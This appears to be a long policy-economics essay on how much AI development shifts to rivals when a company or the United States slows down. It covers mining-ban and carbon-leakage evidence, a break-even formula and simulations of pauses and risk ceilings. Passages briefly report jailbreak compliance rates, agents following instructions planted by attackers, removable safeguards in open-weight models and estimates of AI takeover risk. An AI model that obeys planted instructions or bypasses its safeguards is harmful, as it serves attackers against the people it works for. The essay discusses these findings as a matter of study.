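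*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that world Bitcoin mining power fell by 38% in June 2021 and rebounded by 20% over July and August. It had almost returned to its pre-ban level by December, according to *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022), and reached a record in February 2022.

Mining was already growing outside China, so leakage was probably lower than the almost 100% within about six months that this recovery suggests. American mining power rose from 15.7 exahashes per second in January 2021 to 26.2 in June (an exahash is a billion billion attempts at the puzzle). At that growth rate, it would have reached about 53 by January 2022. It actually reached 71, so only about 18 of the 45 exahashes per second added after June were above the earlier trend.

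Some miners also never stopped operating in China. Cambridge's estimate of China's share of world mining fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22% in September. Miners could hardly have built that much hidden capacity in a month, so Cambridge thinks many had kept mining and used foreign servers to hide their location. Counting these miners as having moved abroad would overstate both the drop in China's mining and the leakage to other countries.

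Market shares can also mislead, because a country's share can rise without any machines moving there. The American share rose from 16.8% in April to 35.4% in August, but removing China's 46% from the total would alone have raised it to 31%. Russia's share rose from 6.8% to 11%, less than the 12.6% that the same calculation gives.

*The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) has the best estimate of leakage from China's ban on cryptocurrency mining because it measures electricity use in mining regions and compares it with use in places that had little mining. After the ban, monthly consumption fell by 1,692 gigawatt-hours in each of China's four main mining provinces and rose by 419 gigawatt-hours in each of five American mining states. Leakage over about two years was therefore (5 × 419) ÷ (4 × 1,692), or 31%.

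The leakage estimate in the same study depends heavily on the comparison used. When George and colleagues analysed the two countries separately, they found a fall of 1,170 gigawatt-hours per Chinese province and a rise of 416 per American state, which would make leakage 44%. They also compared the whole United States with other countries, without adjusting for weather, and found a rise of 8,034 gigawatt-hours. Dividing that by the Chinese fall from the separate analysis would give leakage of 172%. They considered the American figure rather large and used the state data to get a better one.

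The 31% could still be too low, since it includes only electricity use that moved to the United States. Cambridge's data show mining in Kazakhstan growing until October 2021, before power cuts and an internet shutdown interrupted it. George and colleagues found no significant rise in electricity use in other mining countries, but an increase from mining could easily go undetected in national totals.

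Displaced mining was also somewhat dirtier. Leakage was 37% for electricity from fossil fuels, partly because old American coal plants ran for longer. Fortune (2022) reported that renewables' share of Bitcoin's energy fell from 42% to 25% after miners left China's hydroelectric regions. George and colleagues found that fossil-fuel generation in the two countries still fell overall, so a change in the average energy mix is a poor guide to whether a restriction did harm.

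### Scoring an AI slowdown on the same features

The scores below are judgments.

| Case | Mobility of inputs | Capable rivals | Copying from the leader | Security matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon pricing | Low for existing plants, higher for new investment | Many | Low | No |
| State tax credits | High | Many | Low | No |
| Stem-cell limits | Medium | Several | High | No |
| Mining ban | High | Several | Low | No |
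| One AI company slows | High | Several | Medium | Partly |
| The United States slows | Low to medium | One main rival | High | Yes |

A slowdown by one company most resembles the tax credits and the mining ban, because the company's staff and rented chips can quickly move to domestic rivals. Both cases had substantial leakage, so a board that expects almost none should have a specific reason, such as a plan to keep its chips. The earlier three-laboratory example had effort leakage of 60%, which is plausible because it lies between the estimates for the mining ban and the tax credits, though they don't confirm it.

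None of these cases closely resembles an American AI slowdown. Export controls limit the movement of chips, researchers would have to emigrate to join a foreign rival, and China is the only rival near the frontier. These features suggest less effort leakage than when one company slows. The stem-cell case is the most similar in how others could copy American work, but it provides no leakage rate. Scientists abroad could also still read everything that Americans had already published, so a Chinese laboratory that relies on new American models would lose more from a slowdown than they did.

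The biggest gap in these comparisons is that none of the four cases involved a government that feared a rival might gain a decisive military advantage. Miners moved for cheap electricity and companies for lower taxes, so these cases are weak evidence of how much Beijing would spend to win a race. The chip controls do involve security, but they restrict the follower rather than the leader.

### What carries over to AI

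The most useful lesson is how quickly activity relocates. Miners could ship finished machines to sites that already had power, and world mining power began to recover within weeks. Stem-cell researchers had to raise money and set up separate laboratories, which took years. In AI, a cloud company could quickly transfer existing chips to another customer, whereas Huawei's new campus in Inner Mongolia took 20 months to start operating. A company's pause could therefore leak within months, while a year-long American pause would mostly leak through chips that Chinese developers already had or could rent.

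Leakage can also occur when inputs stay where they are but are put to another use. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped using mining in September 2022. Its miners used graphics chips that could also mine other currencies, and they immediately switched many of them. George and colleagues estimate that this offset about 30% of the electricity saving. AI chips are also flexible, unlike Bitcoin machines, which are too specialised to switch in this way, so a rule that stopped only large training runs would leave a developer free to use the same chips for other capability research.

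The leakage rates themselves do not apply to AI. In all four cases, researchers measured effort, in tonnes, dollars, papers or electricity. None of the cases has a defined endpoint to reach, so none can provide a frontier leakage rate.

Formulas from these fields can also give absurd results. Suppose a carbon scheme covers 12% of world emissions and has the average simulated leakage rate of 27%. Extending Chen and colleagues' trend to 72% coverage, which matches the American share of world AI compute, would give a leakage rate slightly below zero. Few real schemes cover nearly that much of the world's emissions, and shares of compute and emissions measure different things. Only the general point that broader participation reduces leakage is safe to use.

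### How a poor comparison biases the estimate

An American slowdown would probably shift much less research abroad than the tax credits imply, because moving a laboratory from Ohio to Indiana is far easier than moving American chips and researchers to China. Extrapolating from the credits would mean expecting nearly all the lost research to reappear abroad. A company's board would make the opposite mistake if it relied on the carbon trade studies and expected almost no leakage. Free permits gave many of the firms in those studies little reason to move, whereas an AI company's customers can switch to a competitor in a day.

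A poorly chosen control group can cause the same errors even after a slowdown has begun. Furman and colleagues argued that a control group should be unaffected by the policy, resemble the affected group beforehand, and be likely to develop as that group would have without the policy. They rejected other stem-cell research as their main control because scientists could easily switch between the two fields and many laboratories worked in both. With that control, the American decline was clear only in 2002 and 2003.

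Suppose an analyst estimated how an American pause affected Chinese laboratories by comparing them with European ones. If both hired American researchers and sped up by 10%, the analyst would find no difference and miss the leakage. If both slowed by 10% because they had fewer American models to copy, the analyst would again find no difference, and would overestimate leakage by missing the slowdown. An American pause may affect every serious AI developer, so a forecast of Chinese progress, published before the pause and based on compute already under construction, would probably be a better benchmark.

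## Calculating the leakage rate at which a slowdown stops paying

A government deciding whether to slow its AI companies only needs to know whether the leakage rate is below the break-even rate, at which the slowdown would do as much harm as good. The break-even rate depends on how much the slowdown would reduce the risk of catastrophe, what the country would give up, and how dangerous the rivals' extra development would be.

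### One planner for the whole world

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs economic growth against extinction in a world with no rivals. A single planner decides how long humanity should run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a small chance, δ, of killing everyone. The planner should keep going until

v = g ÷ δ

Here g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. One percentage point of extinction risk is therefore as bad as permanently losing 6% of consumption.

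If the risk is 1% a year, running AI for another year is as bad as losing 6% of consumption but adds 10% to consumption, so the planner runs it. As people get richer, v rises from 6, and the planner stops when it reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, that takes 40 years, during which humanity runs a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as many economists assume, the planner stops after 4.5 years and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, the planner never starts, because the 12% loss exceeds the 10% gain. Jones describes the two risk figures as "completely made up" and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

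This planner stops the AI everywhere, so applying the result to one country assumes zero leakage. Population size cancels out of Jones's rule because everyone shares both the growth and the danger. A country that stops alone gives up its own growth but may remove only part of the danger.

A little leakage can reverse the result. With a risk of 2% a year and no leakage, the planner should never start. But if rivals replace 20% of the development one country gives up, and their work is equally dangerous, stopping removes only 1.6 points of risk a year. That reduction is worth 9.6% of consumption, less than the 10% the country gives up. Stopping is no longer worthwhile when leakage exceeds about 17%.

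### The break-even formula

The same reasoning works for any slowdown. Let R be the percentage-point fall in the probability of catastrophe if there is no leakage. Let L be the effort leakage rate, measured in progress. Let k be the relative risk of displaced development, which is the risk of a unit of progress made by rivals divided by the risk of the same unit made by the actor that slowed. Let c be the losses from the slowdown, converted into points of catastrophe risk so that they can be subtracted from R.

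Rivals replace a share L of the lost progress, and each unit they replace is k times as dangerous, so a share kL of the risk reduction disappears. What remains is R(1 − kL), and subtracting the cost gives

Net benefit = R(1 − kL) − c

The net benefit is zero when 1 − kL = c/R, which gives

Break-even leakage rate = (1 − c/R) ÷ k

Suppose, for illustration, that a slowdown would cut the risk by 10 points if there were no leakage, and that its drawbacks are as bad as a 2-point increase in risk.

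| Relative risk, k | Net benefit at 25% leakage | At 50% | At 100% | Break-even leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.75 points | 5.5 | 3 | Above 100% |
| 1 | 5.5 | 3 | −2 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 4.25 | 0.5 | −7 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.5 | −7 | −22 | 27% |

The slowdown is worthwhile even when rivals replace all of the lost work, provided they are half as dangerous as the actor slowing down. If they are three times as dangerous, it stops being worthwhile once they replace about a quarter of that work.

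When leakage is negative, a dangerous rival strengthens the case for slowing. In the earlier worked example, a follower with less to copy slowed enough to make effort leakage −18%. The net benefit would be 13.4 points with k at 3 and 9.8 with k at 1.

Jones's numbers give a rough check on the harm from delay. Suppose, as Jones does in a second model, that AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year and cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5%. A one-year delay then leaves consumption about 8% lower in every later year, which is equivalent to about 1.3 points of extinction risk. The deaths that AI would have prevented add 0.5 points, for a total of 1.8, close to the 2 in the table. The total would be lower for anyone who, unlike Jones's planner, thinks human extinction is worse than the same expected number of separate deaths.

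R is much harder to estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert attributed 67% of global catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, but roughly 30% if it is slow. If other risks are the same in both cases, these shares imply that slow progress removes about 1.6 points of AI risk for every point of other risk. R would be 10 only if the other risks came to about 6 points. If they came to 1 point, R would be 1.6, and a slowdown that did 2 points of harm would do more harm than good even with no leakage. A one-year pause would also reduce risk by less than a change from rapid to slow progress. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's example of careful American regulation implies an R of about 35 points.

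### How dangerous displaced development would be

Nobody has measured k. The closest thing to a comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3. The "existential safety" grade covers plans for controlling very capable systems.

| Company | Overall score | Existential safety |
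|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic scores nearly six times as high as DeepSeek, but that ratio is not k, because the overall score includes watermarking, user privacy and whistleblowing policy, and the three Chinese companies lost marks for not publishing a safety framework. Even the best two companies on existential safety got a D+.

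The ranking suggests that k depends on which rival gains. If Anthropic slowed and its customers went to OpenAI, k would probably be close to 1. If they went to xAI, it would be higher. If xAI slowed and Anthropic took over its work, k could well be below 1. Nationality is a poor guide, since Z.ai scores above xAI and a French company has the lowest score. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* similarly reports low and stable risk for the GPT and Claude families and a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk for xAI's Grok.

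American and Chinese models differ more in tests of misuse. In NIST's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

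The gap looks smaller for a newer model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly known attacks hijacked the model, and that it refused most malicious hacking requests. But it never refused to build working exploits in a realistic setting, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did. Its weights are also public, so anyone who runs the model themselves can remove the safeguards. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers releasing highly capable models with public weights.

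For misuse, then, k is probably well above 1 when work moves to a developer that publishes its weights. k would fall if Chinese laboratories kept more of their best models private, as they seem to be doing. These tests provide much less evidence about loss of control, which could begin inside a laboratory before any release. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

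Whether rivals use the leader's safety research could matter as much as their current habits. Gan assumes that the follower accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader. In that model, a year of safety research cuts the danger of a given capability by about 64% at the leader's rate and about 40% at the follower's. If both start with the same knowledge, the follower is about 1.7 times as dangerous as the leader at the same capability after one year and 2.8 times after two. So k can grow during a pause if the leader keeps learning and the follower doesn't, even if nobody becomes more careless. If the follower adopts everything the leader learns, k stays at 1.

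Chinese AI companies have a mixed record of adopting safety practices. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. But a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai had published a risk framework that built on best practice abroad. A year later, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese frontier laboratories still generally treated safety as a matter of complying with regulations, and regulators cared mostly about political content. There were signs of change that autumn. Concordia AI noted that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk, that ByteDance had set up a safety department, and that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages.

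Several people Asia Society spoke to argued that American chip controls make Chinese AI less safe, because laboratories short of compute do less testing. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible, so a policy that lowers L might also raise k. If tighter controls cut leakage from 40% to 30% but raised k from 1.5 to 2, kL would stay at 0.6 and the slowdown would be no better.

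Competition could also make an actor that slowed down less careful once it resumed. Anthropic argues that if Chinese laboratories were level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. An analyst who accepts this should lower R for any slowdown long enough to bring the two sides level, because k covers only the danger of the rivals' own work.

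The largest disagreement about k is over where the danger comes from. If only the most advanced system can trigger a disaster, as *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) again assumes, k is zero until the follower takes the lead, however careless it is. If both countries' programmes are dangerous in themselves, a range of 1 to 3 seems reasonable for work that moves from the United States to China. For work that moves among the top three American laboratories, 1 to 1.5 seems closer, though both ranges are judgments.

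### Caring about who leads

Some decision-makers would regard a Chinese lead as a serious loss even if no catastrophe followed. The main reason, given by Anthropic, is that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that limit.

This concern fits into the formula as an extra cost, equal to the rise in the rival's chance of winning multiplied by how bad that win would be, as a fraction of a catastrophe. In one case of the earlier model of two states, a pause lowered the leader's chance of winning by 26 points, from 88% to 62%. If losing is a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, the extra cost is 2.6 points and the total cost in the example rises from 2 to 4.6. The break-even leakage rate then falls from 80% to 54% if k is 1, and from 27% to 18% if k is 3. If losing is more than about 31% as bad as a catastrophe, the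 slowdown is not worthwhile at any positive leakage rate.

People disagree widely about that fraction. In the payoffs Gan uses for a game between two governments, survival without control of AI is worth 1 and control is worth another 4, so surviving without control is 80% as bad as a catastrophe. Gan says no evidence guides these values. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that winning may be worth much less than advocates of racing suppose, because racing raises the risk that a country loses control of its own AI, and then no government would hold the advantage. On that view, the 26 points overstate what the leader gives up, because some of the wins it forgoes would have ended in disaster.

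If Chinese laboratories seem more likely to cause an accident, that belongs in k. To avoid counting the same risk twice, the extra harm should cover only how China would use AI that it had under control.

### Costs to one country and to the world

The formula so far treats c as fixed, which suits a country that counts only its own lost growth. From the world's point of view, displaced development also brings benefits. If Chinese companies do half of the work that American ones gave up, the world still gets some of the new medicines. If rivals' work is as useful as the work it replaces, the cost shrinks to c(1 − L), and the break-even rate becomes

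(R − c) ÷ (kR − c)

With R at 10 and c at 2, this gives a break-even rate of 100% if k is 1, compared with 80% before, because a fully offset slowdown then changes neither the world's risk nor its growth. The difference is smaller for more dangerous rivals. The break-even rate rises from 53% to 62% if k is 1.5, and from 27% to 29% if k is 3.

The country that slows may also bear most of the losses, while everyone benefits from the lower risk. Americans are about 4% of the world's people. If each American lost the equivalent of 2 points from a slowdown and nobody else lost anything, the average loss per person worldwide would be 0.08 points. A government that considers only its own citizens will therefore reject some slowdowns that would be good for the world, and a company's board that considers only its shareholders will reject more.

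People abroad may still lose a lot from delay. Jones points out that poorer people have more reason to gamble on fast growth, because extra consumption is worth more to them. In the version of the model where the planner stops after 4.5 years, v is only 2.5 for someone who consumes half as much as the average American. For that person, losing 8% of consumption is as bad as 3.2 percentage points of extinction risk, compared with 1.3 points for the average American.

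### Where the straight line fails

In the formula, the benefit falls linearly as leakage rises, and one leakage rate applies to the whole slowdown. This can be badly wrong for a long pause if the danger comes from the most advanced system, because in that case leakage begins only once the follower catches up.

Suppose that each month of delay at the frontier cuts the risk by 1 point, each month of the leader's pause offsets 0.2 points of that reduction, and k is 1.5. Two followers would each need 12 months to catch up. The first starts 12 months behind and copies nothing, so it continues at full speed once it is in front. The second starts six months behind but gets 80% of its progress from copying, so once in front it continues at a fifth of the leader's normal speed.

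| Length of pause | Net benefit, follower that copies nothing | Net benefit, follower that mostly copies |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 12 months | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 18 months | 5.4 | 12.6 |
| 24 months | 1.2 | 15.6 |
| 30 months | −3.0 | 18.6 |

Against the first follower, the leader should resume after 12 months. An analyst who saw no leakage in the first year and assumed there would be none later would expect a 24-month pause to gain 19.2 points, but it gains only 1.2. Applying the 24-month average leakage rate of 50% to a six-month pause would underestimate its benefit as 0.3 points instead of 4.8.

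The break-even formula still works if the analyst applies it to each additional month. With these numbers, extending the pause by a month is worthwhile as long as leakage in that month is below 53%. Once the follower has caught up, that leakage equals its speed as a share of the leader's normal speed, which is 100% for the first follower and 20% for the second. The best length for a pause therefore depends on how fast the follower could advance without a leader to copy.

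### Reporting a range

A useful estimate shows the range for leakage next to the range for the break-even rate, as the table does with figures from earlier examples. For a 12-month American pause, R is 10, c is 2 and k is between 1 and 3. For one company among three equals, c is 1, k is between 1 and 1.5, and R is 4 because its rivals keep working.

| Slowdown and measure | Leakage | Break-even rate | Does it pay? |
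|---|---|---|---|
| American pause, in progress | −18% to 41% | 27% to 80% | Yes, if k is below about 2 |
| American pause, in dates | 0% to 94% | 27% to 80% | Depends on catch-up time |
| One company pauses, in progress | 6% to 28% | 50% to 75% | Yes, throughout |
| One company pauses, in dates | 100% to 112% | 50% to 75% | No |

The 41% leakage rate at the top of the first row applies if China doubles its research compute, copies nothing and normally advances as fast as the United States. At that rate, the pause is worthwhile only if k is below 1.95. A minister can use this threshold to see which belief would change the decision. Someone who thinks Chinese development is three times as dangerous (k = 3) should oppose the pause if they expect China to double its research compute, but could support it if they expect leakage below 27%.

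The last two rows differ because a pause by one of several equally advanced actors reduces total research without delaying the frontier. If only the most advanced system matters, such a pause is not worthwhile at any value of R.

The table measures effort rates in units of progress because k compares units of progress. The single company's leakage was 12% to 60% when measured in compute, and using those figures here would make it wrongly seem to cross the break-even range.

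Averaging each input separately can hide a bad outcome, because a rival that races may also cut corners. Suppose there is an even chance that leakage is 10% with k at 1, or 50% with k at 3. The averages are 30% and 2, which would make an American pause worth 2 points. But the pause gains 7 points in the first case and loses 7 in the second, so on average it is worth nothing.

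## Testing how recommendations change when a rival is added

The break-even formula starts from R, which is how much a slowdown would reduce the risk of catastrophe if nobody offset it. People who recommend a policy often estimate R as if the country that slows down were the only one developing AI. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* tests how much this assumption matters by simulating several policies, first for a leading country alone and then with a follower added. In these simulations, some policies make the leader safer but increase the danger to the world.

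### What goes into the simulation

The simulation covers the same period as Gan's earlier ones, from automated software engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Its main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project that this period would take 18 months at full speed and that the chance of an AI takeover is 75%, or around 40% under careful regulation. The group gave these figures only "for the sake of example". The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. The results are no more certain than these assumptions.

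Gan also assumes that half of the danger comes from having a model of a given strength in use, so it builds up every month the model exists. The other half comes from training a stronger model, so it depends on how far capability advances. Gan further assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of full-speed development, that safety research reduces all later danger, and that the follower learns from this research half as fast as the leader.

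Gan used the 40% figure to set how productive safety research is in the simulation. If a 12-month pause at the start, with normal safety research and no growth in compute, lowers the risk from 75% to 40%, each month of research must remove 8.3% of all later danger. Because the simulation assumes that extra time for safety research works, it is not evidence that it does. It can still show what happens to a policy when a rival enters.

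### Policies that look better without a rival

The middle columns of this table use Gan's optimistic assumption that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes its programme. In the last column, each country stays dangerous until it finishes its own.

| Leader's policy | Risk with no rival | Risk with a follower | Follower's part of that risk | Risk if both programmes run on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
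| Full speed | 75% | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 65% | 97% | 47 points | 99% |
| Only older models may do AI research | 68% | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | About 20% | 29% | 10 points | 94% |

Under the monthly risk ceiling, the leader slows down whenever that month's risk would exceed a fixed limit, and it moves the freed compute to safety research. At full speed, the risk stays below the limit until month 13, so the leader develops AI normally for a year and then spends many months working with very capable models. Without a rival, this would help because the leader would take the last and most dangerous steps with more safety knowledge.

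The follower has no such ceiling. In a full-speed race, the leader finishes in month 18 and ends the danger while the follower is still well behind. Under the leader's ceiling, the leader finishes later, and the follower has time to nearly catch up at a high level of capability. The follower's part of the risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47, while the leader's falls only from 67 to 49. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe drops from 20% to 3%.

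A leakage rate would not reveal this problem. The follower never speeds up in response to the ceiling, so effort leakage is zero or negative. The leader still finishes first, so frontier leakage at the final milestone is zero. An analyst who set R at 10 points (75 minus 65) and leakage at zero would expect the ceiling to reduce the risk by 10 points, before counting its downsides, but in the simulation it raises the risk by 17 points. The formula works only if R includes the danger from the follower's normal programme during the extra months.

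The rule about older models fails for a similar reason. In Gan's version, AI research can use only models that are at least 21 months old, while the AI Futures Project suggested nine months. Progress is fastest near the end, so that is when an old model is furthest behind the newest one. This rule therefore also slows the leader late and gives the follower time to narrow the gap.

Both reversals depend on the assumption that the first arrival ends the danger. If both programmes continue after the first arrival, the ceiling leaves the risk at 99% and the older-model rule lowers it to 97%. The policies then achieve very little but do no harm, because the follower would have completed its dangerous work anyway.

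The pause does much better because it comes at the start, when models are weaker and less dangerous. The follower catches up after 12 months, but only to that low level of capability. The leader then resumes with four times the compute it had when it stopped, pulls ahead again and finishes at about month 23. The follower contributes 10 points of risk, slightly less than in the race.

If both programmes continue, the pause achieves little, because the leader's extra safety knowledge doesn't make a foreign programme safer unless that programme uses it. The choice between 29% and 94% depends on whether the first country to finish could and would stop another country's AI from causing a catastrophe. Nobody knows, so a recommendation that gives only the 29% figure leaves out its most important assumption.

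Slowing down further can also increase the risk. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would reserve 70% of a company's compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Gan puts the risk under this rule at 41% when there is a follower. If the leader cuts the 5% to 0.85%, it keeps its lead throughout, but it takes 47 months to finish and the risk rises to 67%, of which 64 percentage points come from the follower. If both programmes run on, the slower leader has the lower risk, at 67% compared with 86% for the faster one. A slower leader gives the follower more time to copy it, but also more time to learn about safety.

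In the same simulation, the risk is 27% if the United States and China both pause for 12 months, only slightly below the 29% if the leader pauses alone. The benefit of an agreement is that it allows a longer pause. A 24-month pause by both countries lowers the risk to 7%, or to 79% if both programmes run on. In this scenario, the United States would gain almost nothing by waiting for China's agreement before a first short pause, but it would need that agreement for a longer one.

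### Whether the reversals depend on the inputs

Many people think 75% is far too high. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5–10%. A lower figure changes the size of the reversals but not their direction.

To see why, convert each probability P into a cumulative hazard, which is the monthly hazards added up:

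Cumulative hazard = −ln(1 − P)

If every hazard and the ceiling shrink by the same factor, both countries develop AI exactly as before, so every cumulative hazard shrinks by that factor too. Lowering the full-speed risk from 75% to 25% multiplies the leader's cumulative hazard by 0.21. Applying the same factor to the other results gives a risk of 28% for the race, which matches the figure Gan reports. It gives about 35% for the older-model rule, 7% for the pause and 52% for the ceiling, which is still much worse than racing.

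The assumption about how safety research works matters more. The AI Futures Project argues that the best time to slow down is late, because haste is most dangerous then and smarter AI systems can do more of the safety research. In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research is equally productive at every stage. If productivity instead triples over the period and there is no rival, the ceiling lowers the risk by 65 points rather than about 10. Gan does not report a version that combines this assumption with a follower, so the 97% figure does not refute the general case for late slowdowns.

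The ceiling is also a crude version of what the AI Futures Project has in mind. The group wants outside assessors to judge each company's risk, which would reward companies for using safer designs or withdrawing a misaligned model. The leader in Gan's simulation can only slow down and do more safety research. But the group concedes that more time at lower capability levels may be better if rivals can easily steal or copy models, as they can in the simulation.

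An early pause is the safer recommendation for someone unsure how safety research works. Across ten sets of assumptions about that research, again with no rival, a pause with safety research lowered the risk by 21 to 68 points. The ceiling lowered the risk by as much as 74 points, but it raised the risk in four of the ten sets, by as much as 24 points.

### Changing the follower

Gan also varies how fast the follower catches up with a paused leader. In the last column of this table, the pause lasts for as long as the leader can stay ahead.

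| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Risk after a 12-month pause | Risk after the longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% | 29% |
| Copies at half the rate | 14.9 months | 25% | 18% |
| Own research a quarter slower | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |

Better security against copying looks more valuable than chip controls here, but the table assumes that security halves the follower's copying while chip controls cut its own research by only a quarter. Small cuts of equal size have about the same effect, with a 10% reduction in either adding about 0.6 months.

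The 4.4-month catch-up time mentioned earlier comes from a test in which the follower has as much compute as the leader but gains nothing by copying, so it closes the gap through its own research alone.

The earlier compute estimates cast some doubt on the 12-month catch-up time, which requires the follower's own research to be as slow as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute. They put China at 9–14% of the world's AI compute and the United States at 72%, so China has between an eighth and a fifth as much as the United States. With a research elasticity of one half, China's own research would run at about 35–44% of the American pace, compared with 13% in the simulation. Gan's intermediate cases, at 27% and 42%, have catch-up times of 9.1 and 7.6 months.

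A catch-up time of about eight months would therefore fit the chip counts better, if Chinese developers use their chips as well as American developers do and devote the same share of them to research. They probably do neither, so a catch-up time between eight and 12 months seems more reasonable than either figure.

If both programmes run to completion, the follower's safety knowledge matters more than a few months of catch-up time. After a 12-month pause, the 94% risk falls to 62% if the follower learns as fast as the leader, and to 47% if it still learns more slowly but adopts half of the leader's findings. A leader that expects its rival to keep going therefore has a strong reason to share its safety research, as long as the findings don't also help the rival build more capable models.

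### A rival that deliberately speeds up

All these results assume that the follower's research effort follows a fixed plan, which is their main limitation. The follower copies less when the leader has less to copy, but it never puts in more effort because the leader has paused. The simulation therefore leaves out both the response that opponents of a pause fear most and the possibility that China would choose to slow down.

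The catch-up formula gives a rough estimate of how much sooner a follower would catch up if it accelerated. A follower six months behind, with a 12-month catch-up time, does its own research at about a fifth of the leader's pace. If it doubles its research compute when the pause begins, and the elasticity is one half, its own research becomes 41% faster and it catches up in about 10 months. If it merges its laboratories and this makes its own research 3.2 times as fast, as in the earlier merger example, it catches up in about six months.

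The leader loses only two months if the follower's compute doubles, because this follower gets most of its progress from copying. A merger of China's laboratories would be far more serious, and a government planning a 12-month pause on these assumptions should be ready to restart after six months if one happens. The faster follower would also have less time to learn about safety before reaching dangerous capabilities, so the risk would probably exceed 29%, but Gan did not simulate this case.

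### A risk limit and a deadline together

Many proposals promise to keep the danger below a limit and stay ahead of China. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests whether a proposal can do both. The paper represents the rival only as a permitted delay, the maximum number of months any milestone can be late.

The limit in this test is a hazard of 4.9% a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, merely having the final model in use would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If the leader used all its compute for safety research, at the productivity implied by the 40% judgment, each halving would take 2.9 months and the full reduction would take 17.2 months.

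Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the time available is 18 months plus the permitted delay. If safety research is only half as productive, the job takes twice as long. The lowest productivity at which both promises could hold, as a share of the fitted value, is therefore

Minimum productivity = 17.2 ÷ (18 + permitted delay)

| Permitted delay | Minimum for any plan | Enough for one specific plan |
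|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 6 months | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 3 months | 0.82 | 1.11 |

Gan calculated the values for 12 months. The other two rows apply the same formulas to shorter delays and keep the limit fixed.

The leader must reach the minimum, but that would be enough only if it could spend all its compute on safety research while also developing AI. The last column describes a plan that would work. The leader does only safety research for the whole permitted delay, then repeats its original development schedule. Because it now has more chips, development needs a smaller share of its compute, and the rest goes to safety. With a 12-month delay, development needs only an eighth of the compute. Customers get nothing until month 30, so few companies would adopt such a plan voluntarily.

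With a three-month delay, this plan requires safety research to be 11% more productive than the AI Futures Project's judgment implies. Someone who thinks China is three months behind and copies nothing, but still promises to meet this limit without losing the lead, is therefore assuming a great deal about safety research. With an eight-month delay, which is closer to the estimate from chip counts, the minimum is 0.66.

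If safety research turns out to be weak, a government that enforces the limit loses the lead. Gan's ceiling delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Nobody has measured this productivity, so anyone who promises both to enforce the limit and to keep the lead should state which takes priority if they conflict.

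### When a lost lead becomes permanent

The harm from losing the lead depends on whether the loser could recover it. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models two economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. A lead becomes self-reinforcing if these differences widen one another faster than imitation narrows them.

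This can happen even if AI does not improve itself. Wider use can produce data that improves the technology, and better technology can encourage wider use. When hardware is plentiful, the gap grows if

strength of use → quality × strength of quality → use > fade rate of the quality lead × fade rate of the use lead

In one illustrative case, both strengths are 0.9 and both leads fade at 0.2 a year. The product of the strengths (0.81) is larger than the product of the fade rates (0.04), so the gap widens. In another, the strengths are 0.05 and 0.1 and both leads fade at 0.25 a year. The product of the strengths (0.005) is now smaller than the product of the fade rates (0.0625), so the follower catches up.

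Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different values. The economies converged in only about 20% of them, whether the leader's head start lasted three months or 24. A longer head start mostly made the divergence more severe. When investment responded quickly, it raised the share of runs in which the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years from 46% to 62%.

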